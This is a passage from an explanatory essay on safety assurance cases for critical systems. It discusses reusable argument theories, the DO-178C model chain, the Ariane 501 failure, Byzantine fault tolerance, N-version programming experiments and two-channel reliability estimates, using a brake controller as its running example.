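The dad can leave the statistics to the researcher, but she has never met Tim, so the dad has to make the decision about him. The main argument still has to establish four things after a specialist subject is moved out of it.

- The theory is credible. The authors can support this by saying who wrote and reviewed it, whether practitioners accept it and where people have used it before.
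- The theory suits this system and this use. A theory based on short trips in town may be a poor guide to a long drive over a mountain pass.
- The theory's conditions hold. If it covers only drivers with at least a year's experience, the argument must show that Tim has driven for a year.
- The evidence is relevant and strong enough. An accident record that covers only the last three months would not do much to support the second topic.

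A case can fail on any of the last three even if the theory is excellent. For example, the brake company might apply a good theory of testing to results from the wrong version of the software.

Conditions that were never written into the theory are harder to deal with. Suppose its statistics come from young men driving alone, but Jon will be in the car, and perhaps two of his friends. The dad has to confront this restriction if the theory includes "the driver is alone" as a side-claim. But if it is only implicit in a table of data, he may never find out, because he no longer has to read the table. The same worry applies to hazard specialists who assume that drivers never press both pedals at once.

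Bloomfield and Rushby respond that evaluators should be able to examine theories and models in depth, as well as the argument, and should check that they are consistent with one another. This helps an evaluator who already suspects a problem, but it helps the dad less because he has no reason to look at that table.

### Theories as subroutines

Programmers have two common ways to reuse code. With a macro, the computer pastes a copy of the code wherever the macro's name appears. A subroutine stays in one place, and the program calls it with particular inputs.

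Many assurance tools offer templates, which are ready-made pieces of argument with blanks to fill in. Bloomfield and Rushby compare ordinary templates to macros. An author copies the diagram into the case, fills in the blanks, and then has to justify the result along with everything else. They compare a theory's template to a subroutine. This template contains the full argument for a subcase, including why each step is valid, so reviewers can examine it once and afterwards check only each use of it.

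One example uses CLEAR, a notation from Honeywell for writing requirements, which has its own analysis tools. A theory about CLEAR might have the top claim "requirements for x are correct", where x is a parameter. The system in the example is a safety monitor called ArduCopter AFS, for ArduCopter, a drone with open-source autopilot software. Instantiating the theory for this system means replacing x with "ArduCopter AFS" throughout the template, so the top claim becomes "requirements for ArduCopter AFS are correct".

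The theory's template includes side-claims that the user has to support for the system in question. Some of these are preconditions, which the user must establish before applying the theory. For CLEAR, one precondition is "requirements for x are written in CLEAR". If the monitor's requirements were written in ordinary English, the theory would not apply, and the engineers should discover this before they collect evidence for it.

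Software can check some of this. In the tool that Varadarajan and colleagues describe, each blank in a template has a type, and the tool checks that what the author enters is of that type. It could reject a person's name where the theory needs a piece of software. People would still have to judge whether Tim is the sort of young man the theory is about.

In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) loosen the comparison with subroutines. They let authors either expand an instantiated theory in place, like a macro, or refer to it, like a subroutine. Expansion lets the evaluator see the whole chain of reasoning in one tree, which appeals to anyone who prefers a single argument. But Bloomfield and Rushby also say that reviewers assess an expanded subcase as part of the main argument, which would bring back the reading that the theory was supposed to save. Reviewers can avoid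 this if they have already accepted the theory and only need to check how it was filled in, so the amount of reading saved depends more on that earlier acceptance than on whether the theory is expanded.

### Accepting a theory in advance

Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory "pre-certified" when people already accept its general review. A new assurance case then has to justify only its use of the theory. This saves time in the same way as a subroutine that programmers can call without first inspecting its code.

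Bloomfield and Rushby expect widely used theories to reach this status as their assessments become generally accepted. Reviewers of a new case could then spend less time on individual nodes and more on the choice of theories and the "glue logic" that joins them. For the brake controller, the glue logic would include the argument that the tests cover every software fault that could cause a listed hazard. Neither a theory of testing nor a theory of hazard analysis can supply that argument, since each covers only one subject.

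In the *Nutshell* summary, Bloomfield and Rushby make a one-line proposal: "Standards bodies should deliver theories not guidelines." They may be thinking of standards like DO-178C, which lists objectives without explaining why they are enough. A published theory would have had to include the committee's reasons and the conditions under which they hold. A company with an unusual design could then check which reasons still applied, instead of meeting every objective and hoping that is enough.

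This would require more of standards committees. Committee members can agree that engineers should measure test coverage without agreeing on what the measurement proves. To publish a theory, they would have to agree on that too, or record where they differ. The published theory would at least have an owner who could issue a correction if somebody found a mistake.

Mistakes would matter more, because a flaw in a pre-certified theory affects every case that relies on it. But engineers could trace such a flaw more easily than one in copied arguments, by looking up which cases cite the theory.

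Named theories also provide a short way to describe a case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest listing the theories it uses and the models to which the authors applied them. For the brake controller, the list might begin:

| Theory | Applied to |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The controller's functions |
| Tolerating the failure of one processor | The two-processor hardware design |
| Testing against requirements | Software version 3 |

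An evaluator who knows that the car ships with version 4 can see from the last row that something is wrong, without opening the test records. She can't tell from the list whether each theory's conditions hold, so she would still need to look at the side-claims.

### Less review, or the same review elsewhere?

For a single case, delegation mostly moves the work. In the made-up count for Tim, it even added four nodes. The saving comes when somebody uses the theory again. Suppose the dad later has to approve other young drivers, and he and the researcher don't need to repeat her review:

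| Drivers | Nodes read, one full argument each | Nodes read, one shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | 80 | 57 |
| 10 | 400 | 161 |

The right-hand column is 31 nodes for the theory plus 13 for each driver. Separation saves reading from the second driver onwards, but only because it takes just four nodes to show that the theory is credible and fits the driver. If it took 30, each driver would need 39 nodes instead of 13, and the dad would have to approve 32 drivers before the shared theory saved any reading. A theory with many delicate conditions may therefore save very little reading, however often people use it.

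The count also holds only if later reviewers accept the first review. If a regulator wants to review the theory afresh each time, the 31 nodes must be counted again in every case. The same is true if an author revises the theory often, unless somebody can show that the revisions don't matter for the case at hand.

A theory can be worth developing for a single system. If ten applications on one aircraft use the same health monitoring, the engineers can cite one theory ten times in the same case. Bloomfield and Rushby count this among the benefits, along with avoiding what they call "homespun" treatments of standard subjects. They also recommend first developing even new, specially written parts of an argument as reusable theories. But a general theory usually has to cover more situations than one system needs, so the company pays for unnecessary work if nobody reuses it.

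Of the examples in the Assurance 2.0 papers, the ArduCopter case comes closest to a trial of this approach. Varadarajan and colleagues built an assurance case for the software of a drone that makes surveillance flights within a fixed perimeter, and they defined and used four theories. One theory covered static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. Its top claim had blanks for the tool, the code, the type of code, the software component, the property and the environment, which the team filled in for ArduCopter.

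So the method can be applied to realistic software. But the team both defined and used the theories, which makes this closer to the first row of the table than the last. They describe the finished case as large, and checking it as time-consuming and intellectually challenging for both authors and evaluators. They don't compare the time it took with the time a conventional case would have needed. They say they were still working on the problem of possible conflicts between theories in the same case.

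Even with a good library of theories, a company can't reuse everything it delegates. Another company could use the same theory of testing, but the brake controller's test results and hazard list apply to only one product, and somebody has to review them in full. Moving them out of the argument sends them to the right specialist but doesn't make them shorter. The same is true of most of the models. The circuit diagram and the requirements describe this controller and perhaps a few similar ones, and if the description is wrong, every theory the company applies to it gives the wrong answer about the car.

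## System models: whether a claim about a description holds of the system

To test the claim "the brake software is correct", the company needs a description of what the software is supposed to do. That description is one of the models that Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists review outside the argument. The source code and the sentence "the car brakes whenever the driver presses the pedal" are also models. Each model leaves out most of what is true of the car, so a claim about a model could be correct even if the car is dangerous.

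Engineers mostly measure properties in detailed models, such as the time a handover takes. Whoever approves a self-driving car wants to know whether it is safe in traffic, which is a claim about a much more abstract model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose vision system identifies a certain percentage of objects correctly in tests. That percentage doesn't establish that the car is safe, because it doesn't show which objects the system misses. Missing one object in a hundred might be acceptable if the missed objects are distant signs, but not if they are children.

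Whether a claim about a model holds of the system also depends on what the model includes. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of reusable designs and arguments, point out that the meaning of a safety property depends on the boundary and level of detail that engineers choose. They describe a mobile robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because its designers never gave it a way to stop early for moving obstacles. McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss robotaxis that got in the way of emergency services. A taxi may look safe in a model that contains only the taxi, its passengers and nearby road users, because the model omits people elsewhere in the city who are harmed when the taxi delays an ambulance.

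### From code to requirements

An assurance case therefore has to carry claims from detailed models up to abstract ones. It does this with substitution steps of the general form "property A of model P ensures property B of model Q". Usually either the property or the model stays the same, and these two kinds of step need different justifications.

DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, has a chain of models that shows how this works. At the top are the system requirements. Below them come the high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and the low-level requirements, which Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, describe as contracts imposed on the individual software modules. Then come the source code and the executable code that the computer runs. If the brake company used the same chain, part of it might look like this:

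- High-level requirement: if one processor stops, the other takes over within 50 milliseconds.
- Low-level requirements: each processor sends the other a message every 10 milliseconds. If two messages in a row fail to arrive, the receiver marks the sender as dead, ignores it until the controller restarts, and takes over within a further 30 milliseconds.
- Source code: a counter goes up by one for each missed message and returns to zero when a message arrives, unless it has already reached 2.

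The property is the same at every step of this chain. The company argues that the code is correct with respect to the low-level requirements, that those requirements are correct with respect to the high-level ones, and so on. To justify each step, it must show that the two models correspond.

The informal way to do this is traceability analysis, in which engineers link each item in one model to the matching items in the other. Rushby found two main subclaims in what DO-178C requires between the system requirements and the high-level requirements. Everything in the system requirements must appear correctly in the high-level requirements, and everything in the high-level requirements must be there because the system requirements call for it. Checking in both directions catches omissions and unnecessary additions. But a link only records somebody's judgment that two items match, so a reviewer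 still has to read both. DO-178C has five more objectives here, including that the high-level requirements be verifiable. Rushby thinks some of these are meant to increase confidence that people can do the comparison properly.

The formal way is to prove the correspondence. Suppose the engineers model the requirement about dead processors with two states, "alive" and "dead". A processor may stay alive, go from alive to dead, or stay dead, but it may not come back to life. The code has three states, the counter values 0, 1 and 2. The engineers define a mapping h from the code's states to the requirement's states:

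h(0) = alive, h(1) = alive, h(2) = dead.

They then check that whenever the code can move from state s to state s′, the requirement allows a move from h(s) to h(s′). The code has five possible moves: 0→0, 0→1, 1→0, 1→2 and 2→2. The first three map to alive→alive, 1→2 maps to alive→dead, and 2→2 maps to dead→dead. The requirement allows all of these. If the programmer had forgotten the exception for a counter that has reached 2, the code could also move from 2 to 0. The proof would then fail, because this move maps to dead→alive, which the requirement does not allow.

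Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism. Because the code starts in a state that maps to "alive", anything that can never happen in the requirement's model can never happen in the code either. But the two-state model has no clock, so the proof doesn't show that the handover takes less than 50 milliseconds. Code whose counter stayed at 0 forever would also pass, because it would never make a forbidden move. The engineers have to show separately that the counter goes up when it should.

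Other steps in the argument keep the same model but change the property. For example, the company may know that tests based on the requirements achieved MC/DC, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program, and want to conclude that the same program contains no unreachable code. There is only one model, so comparing descriptions won't help, and the company needs a theory of testing that explains why the conclusion follows. The step to "Tim is a safe driver" also changed the property.

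Sometimes both change, as when the company measures test coverage of the source code and draws a conclusion about the executable code. It's safer to split this into two steps, because a testing specialist can judge whether the coverage supports a conclusion about the source code but might not know whether the compiler adds code.

### Why two small steps can be better than one

DO-178C assigns software to a level according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical. For Levels A to C, developers have to write both high-level and low-level requirements, but for Level D they can go directly from the executable code to the high-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructed the argument implicit in the guidelines, and it has the same structure: the arguments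 about low-level requirements first appear at Level C. (Bloomfield and Rushby at one point also include Level E among the levels that skip the link, but Level E has no objectives at all.)

The claim is that the code satisfies its high-level requirements, with or without the low-level requirements as an extra link. Bloomfield and Rushby say the link is there because people have less confidence in one large step than in two small ones. Less confidence may be enough at Level D, and leaving out the low-level requirements saves money. Bloomfield and Rushby say the regulations treat Level A as suitable where the chance of failure must be no more than about one in a billion, usually per hour of flight, and Level D where one in a thousand is acceptable.

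It isn't obvious that an extra step should increase confidence, since it adds something else that could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for both effects with a formula:

confidence in C = f × confidence in (W and S).

Here C is the claim, S is the subclaim, W is the side-claim, and f is a factor for how strong the justification is. Suppose reviewers are certain of every subclaim and side-claim, and that f is 0.90 for a single step from code to high-level requirements. If the argument takes two steps instead, their factors multiply, so two equal factors must each be above √0.90, or about 0.95, for the longer route to be better. Two steps at 0.98 give 0.96, but two steps at 0.90 give only 0.81. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby would use such figures mainly to compare arguments, because they don't trust the absolute values.

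The handover shows why f might be higher for small steps. With low-level requirements, one reviewer compares the counter in the code with the requirement "two messages in a row". Another adds the 20 milliseconds it takes to notice two missed messages to the 30 it takes to switch, and gets 50. Both checks are easy. Without the low-level requirements, a reviewer would have to work out from the code both what the software does and whether it does it fast enough. The intermediate model only helps if somebody keeps it up to date, because otherwise reviewers are comparing the code with requirements that no longer apply.

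The chain stops at the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies fundamentally on those requirements and on a separate safety process. If the system requirements leave out a dangerous situation, the company could justify every step below them and still have unsafe software.

### What a review of a model should cover

Specialists who review a model separately need to check at least five things. Some of the answers hold for every use of the model, but others depend on the particular use, so the main argument has to cover those again.

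| Check | Brake controller example | Does the main argument have to recheck it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | No two requirements give different handover times | No, unless somebody edits the model |
| Fidelity to the built system | The circuit diagram matches the wiring on the board | Partly: it must show that the boards in the cars match the one the reviewers examined |
| Version | The diagram is for the board with the new processor | Yes |
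| Environment | The model assumes the temperatures and road surfaces that the car will meet | Yes |
| Range of validity | Engineers compared the model of stopping distance with real stops up to 130 km/h | Yes: the specialists establish the range, and the main argument shows that the car stays within it |

Internal consistency covers meanings as well as numbers. A program that uses an aircraft's ground speed where it needs air speed may look correct, because both are speeds and may be in the same units. Shankar and colleagues label each value in the requirements, design and code with the physical quantity it represents, so that a tool can catch this kind of error. Such labelling matters most where one team defines a quantity and another uses it. Rushby wants authors to state a claim's assumptions where they define the claim, and users to check those assumptions wherever they rely on it.

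Fidelity is harder to settle once and for all. Shankar and colleagues say that models of the environment, the operators and the physical equipment must be sufficiently accurate approximations, but what is sufficient depends on the claim. A brake model that ignores heat might predict a single stop from 50 km/h very well, but it would be a poor guide to a long mountain descent, when the brakes get hot and grip less. The specialists can't approve such a model for every purpose, but they can report the size of its errors and the conditions under which they measured them. Whoever writes the main argument can then decide whether the model is accurate enough for the claim.

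### The loss of Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

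Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the engineers kept the feature so the two rockets would have the same software.

While it ran, the software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted the value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not get that high in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the conversion failed. The backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung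 the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The assumption that the engineers carried over was that the rocket would gain horizontal velocity slowly enough for the horizontal bias to fit in 16 bits. In terms of substitution, the property stayed the same and the model changed. The unit worked correctly on an Ariane 4 trajectory, and the project concluded that it would work correctly on an Ariane 5 trajectory. That step needed a side-claim something like this:

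- For as long as the alignment software runs on this rocket, the horizontal bias stays between −32,768 and 32,767.

On Ariane 5 the side-claim was false, and people could have discovered this before the launch. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board thought a ground test with simulated signals would have revealed the failure. The unit's specification mentioned no limits on its use, and the Board wrote that declaring such limits "would have served to identify any non-compliance" with the new trajectory.

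But the engineers had already considered this variable, and doing so didn't help. They had found seven variables whose conversion might fail, but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision, but the Board found no reference to the justification in the source code. The volume of documentation effectively hid the assumption from outside reviewers, although nobody had meant to hide it.

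A written side-claim would probably have exposed the error only if it had been specific and in the right place. If it had said that the horizontal bias was "physically limited", an engineer could have supported it with Ariane 4's flight record, which had no such failures. If it had included a number, somebody would have had to calculate the value for Ariane 5, and would have needed the trajectory to do so. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

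Traceability could also have helped. A reviewer who asked which Ariane 5 requirement called for the alignment software to run after lift-off would have found that none did. Removing the feature would have prevented this failure even if everyone had overlooked the conversion.

The project's tests missed the problem because each stage relied on another. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but not on an Ariane 5 trajectory, because the specification didn't include one. The system engineers simulated many complete flights, including the planned trajectory, but in 1992 they had decided to simulate the two units in software instead of using the real ones, partly on the grounds that the real units should count as fully qualified by the earlier tests. The Board accepted the engineers' reasons as technically valid, but saw a "definite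 risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment.

The failure occurred mainly because nobody compared the unit's limits with the conditions of its new use. Someone who prefers a single argument could blame separate review, but a single tree would not have supplied the missing trajectory either, and a reader probably would not have noticed one unprotected conversion among everything else about a rocket.

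### When to trust a separate review

The Board's recommendations suggest that before a company relies on a separately reviewed model, it should have a list of restrictions on the model's use, with numbers where possible. The list should include implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents. The company should also have data on the new conditions, so that it can compare each restriction with the expected values and see the margin. For Ariane 5, that meant including trajectory data in the specifications and test requirements.

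The company should also test as much of the real equipment together as it can, with realistic inputs. Results that match the model's predictions, including near the edges of its range, are evidence that the boundary is in the right place. The Board accepts simulators in place of real parts only after a careful check that earlier tests covered everything the simulators leave out. It also wants outsiders to review the specifications, code and justifications, and to judge the substance of the arguments instead of just confirming that somebody did the checks.

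This evidence can't show that the list of restrictions is complete, just as McGeorge and Glomsrud's contracts can't show that the list of assumptions is. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of studies on how to divide the safety of a system into separate local concerns, so nobody can say how often a boundary like the one on Ariane 5 turns out to be unsafe.

Some boundaries are still much safer than others. Suppose the brake company wants to sell its controller for a delivery van. The counter that detects a dead processor depends on the messages between the two processors, not on the vehicle's weight. If the van uses the same hardware and software, and the electrical supply and temperatures are within the tested limits, reviewers can reasonably accept the earlier review of the counter model. The model of stopping distance depends directly on weight, so they should ask for new tests with a fully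 loaded van.

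## Design theories: whether a fault-tolerance result can be reviewed once and reused

The counter in the brake controller detects a processor failure only if the processor stops sending messages. A damaged processor might keep sending its message every 10 milliseconds while calculating the wrong brake pressures. The counter would stay at 0 and the other processor would never take over, yet the proof about the counter would still be correct. The error would be in the fault hypothesis, the assumption about what kinds of faults can occur and how many at once.

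A fault hypothesis is one part of a design theory. Specialists who review such a theory separately need at least five things from it. For the two-processor design, they might be:

- Fault hypothesis: at most one processor fails, and it fails by stopping.
- Mechanism: each processor counts missed messages from the other and takes over after two.
- Theorem or argument: the survivor needs 20 milliseconds to notice the failure and 30 to switch.
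- Conditions of use: messages between healthy processors always arrive on time.
- Delivered claim: if one processor stops, the other takes over within 50 milliseconds.

If a loose cable violated the condition about messages, each processor would treat the other as failed, and both would try to control the brakes.

### Why three processors are not enough

Suppose the company now wants a controller that keeps working however its processors fail, even if they send different data to different places. It plans to have several processors calculate the brake pressure and use the majority result. Healthy processors are sure to agree only if they start from the same pedal reading, and a faulty sensor may give them different ones. Connecting them all to one wire doesn't solve this, because a faulty unit can put a borderline signal on the wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1 (Lamport,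 Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, 1982).

The processors therefore have to exchange what they received. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) defines what the exchange must achieve. Each processor starts with its own value, such as a sensor reading, and ends with a list of all the processors' values. All the healthy processors must end with the same list, and the entry for each healthy processor must be its actual starting value. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as the healthy ones agree on it.

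Until Pease and colleagues published this work, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. To see why they can't, suppose processor A sends an order to B and C, which then report to each other what they received. B receives "brake" from A, but C reports that A sent it "release". There are two possible explanations:

- A is healthy and sent "brake" to both, but C is faulty and misreports it. B must brake, because a healthy processor has to follow a healthy A.
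- A is faulty and sent "brake" to B and "release" to C. B and C are both healthy, so they must do the same thing.

B receives identical messages in both situations, so it must brake in both. But in the second situation, C receives "release" from A and a report of "brake" from B, which is what it would receive if A were healthy and B faulty. By the same reasoning, C must release, so the two healthy processors do opposite things.

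Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper has a rigorous proof, which covers any number of further exchanges. The risk of accepting a plausible but false proof is a good reason to have specialists review the theory instead of asking every evaluator to judge it.

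The result for three processors also rules out tolerating two faults with six processors. If some method worked for six, three processors could each simulate two of them. One fault among the three would affect at most two of the simulated processors, which the method could tolerate, so three processors could tolerate one fault, contradicting the result. The same argument shows that 3f processors are too few for any number of faults f, so the design needs at least 3f + 1, which is four processors for one fault and seven for two.

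Having 3f + 1 processors is also enough. With four processors and one fault, every processor first sends its value to the others, then passes on the values it received. Each healthy processor then has three reports of every other processor's value and takes the majority, or a default if all three differ. If the original sender is healthy, at most one of the three reports is false. If the sender is faulty, the other three processors are healthy and pass on its messages faithfully, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same result.

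Tolerating two faults requires seven processors and three rounds of messages. In the 1982 version of the procedure, distributing one value takes 9 messages with four processors and 156 with seven. Lamport and colleagues say the only way to reduce these requirements is to assume something about how components fail, for example that a computer may stop responding but will never respond incorrectly. They don't think designers can make such assumptions when a system must be extremely reliable.

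Signing messages is another way to reduce the number of processors needed. Three processors can tolerate one fault if a faulty processor can't alter a message it passes on without being caught. A simple arithmetic code can serve as the signature against random faults, but protecting against an attacker requires cryptography. A safety case and a security case could therefore cite the same theorem but need different evidence that its conditions hold.

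### Seven processors in a real car

Reviewers can check the theorem without knowing anything about cars. But its conditions describe the equipment, so the main argument has to deal with them:

| Subject | What the theory's reviewers settle | What the main argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | Seven processors can tolerate any two faults | No more than two faults will be present at once |
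| Procedure | Three rounds of messages produce agreement | The software carries out those three rounds correctly |
| Missing messages | Silence does no harm if the receiver can detect it | Messages have a maximum delay, and the processors' clocks stay close together |
| Sender's identity | The proof assumes that a faulty processor can't impersonate a healthy one | Messages travel over fixed lines, or the fault count includes the switches |
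| Broken cables | A broken cable counts as a faulty processor | Cables and processors together cause no more than two faults |

The row about missing messages depends on an unstated second theory. All clocks drift, so the processors must keep resetting them, even when some processors are faulty. Lamport and colleagues say this is as difficult as the agreement problem. An author who cites the theorem about agreement therefore also has to cite one about clocks, and check that the two allow for the same faults.

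The procedure guarantees only that healthy processors use the same pedal reading. If the sensor is faulty, they may all agree on a wrong reading, so the company still needs several sensors and a separate argument that enough of them will work.

### How likely are three faults?

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of residual doubt is a design that tolerates two faults. Before accepting the risk of a third fault, the developers have to estimate its likelihood and consequences.

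Suppose each of the seven processors has a probability p = 0.0001 of failing during a mission, and that they fail independently. There are 35 ways to choose three processors out of seven, and the chance that four or more fail is negligible in comparison. So

P(three or more fail) ≈ 35 × p³ = 35 × 0.0001³ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 3.5 in 100 billion. This looks like a risk that anyone would accept.

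Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance per mission that a single cause disables at least three processors together. It might be a power surge, water in the housing or a mistake in software that they all run. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is more than 28,000 times as likely as three independent failures, so it accounts for nearly all of the risk. Adding processors hardly helps if the cause can disable the larger group too:

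| Processors | Faults tolerated | Chance of too many independent faults | Total chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 in 100 million | 1.06 in a million |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 1.00 in a million |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 in 100 trillion | 1.00 in a million |

These figures are made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If each processor were ten times as likely to fail, three independent failures would be a thousand times as likely, and the shared cause would still be almost 30 times as likely as those failures. With the original figures, the company could claim that the shared cause is no more likely than three independent failures only if it showed that the shared cause happens less than once in about 28 billion missions.

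Redundant systems have failed from shared causes. The two inertial units on Ariane 501 ran the same software and failed at almost the same time. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

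If all seven processors run the same program, one programming mistake can affect them all. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The idea comes from hardware, where parts that wear out independently make good backups for one another. But a later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, cautions that this reasoning doesn't immediately apply to software, whose faults are design mistakes.

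Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people write independently also fail independently. They gave students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, the same specification for an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran each of the 27 resulting programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

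Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply there would have been about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The researchers' test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

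Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle they form, which may be 0 or 180 degrees depending on which point is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. One version failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed only 37 times, but the first version also failed on each of those occasions. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers didn't prevent such overlaps.

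Voting still reduced failures in the experiment by a factor of about 18. In their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 600. An assurance case that assumed independence would therefore have overstated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

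### The dispute about the experiment

The result annoyed some advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them as objecting that the programs were small, the programmers were students, and 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. They also argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In the advocates' own study, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

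Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A vote fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, and in their experiment faults that looked unrelated often caused this. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA study. They also thought its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs could not differ much.

The critics' concern about scale was reasonable, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. A NASA-led group later ran a similar analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). That group included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, so the second result is hard to attribute to one side's methods. Like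 the first, however, it came from university programmers.

A better process might still reduce shared failures, but for an assurance case the company has to supply evidence that it did, which may be impossible at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for ultra-reliable software, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

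More companies now face this question in practice. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them cheap to write. A company could now afford 27 versions of its brake software, but it would still have to find out how often they fail together.

### Why independent programmers fail on the same inputs

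Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so programmers who never communicate will still tend to fail on the same ones. Knight and Leveson's students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. If two programmers work independently, both versions fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

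P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is an additional risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of the others. A single version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in a million, which is 100 times less often. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version is much more likely to fail too.

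Teams that use different methods may find different inputs difficult. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives a formula from Littlewood and Miller for this situation:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures how far the two methods have trouble with the same inputs. It could be negative, and the pair would then do better than independence predicts. Rushby warns that it is hard to estimate, so a company can't assume that using two programming languages or two suppliers has made it small.

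### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this covariance by making a different claim about the second program. In a 2012 paper, whose argument Rushby had already presented in these slides, they consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe by itself, for example by shutting down a nuclear reactor. Channel A is complex and fails on a given demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it might contain no faults. Its probability of being imperfect is p_B, which one can think of as the fraction of channels produced by the same development process that would be imperfect.

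If B is perfect, the system never fails to shut down. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that B fails whenever A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is valid here because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A will fail on a given demand. Learning that B has failed on that demand would change it, because the failure suggests that the demand is hard.

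In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. For example, the same misunderstood requirement could make both channels wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability C, and conservatively assume that if the shared problem exists, both channels fail. The assessor's estimate is then approximately

C + P_A × P_B,

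where P_A and P_B are average estimates that leave out the shared problem. This requires the assessor to believe that C covers every connection between the two estimates. Rushby's example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, and 1 in 1,000 for each of the others. The product is one in a million, so the total is 1.1 in 100,000, and C contributes ten-elevenths of it. The shared cause dominates again.

The claim about B also has to be credible. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 27 programs turned out to be imperfect. If B came from a process like theirs, p_B would be at least 0.78, and the formula would give almost no improvement over A alone. Rushby has in mind a much simpler B, which engineers prove correct with software tools. Even then, he expects most of the remaining doubt to be about whether they proved the right property.

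Either channel can act by itself, so the chance of a false alarm is roughly the sum of the two channels' chances, and adding the second channel increases it. An unnecessary reactor shutdown may only cost money, but the brake controller's hazard list includes braking when not asked to. A second channel that can apply the brakes would increase that hazard while reducing the other one on the list. The company might do better to have the second channel warn the driver, if a warning would come soon enough to help.

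### Using the design again

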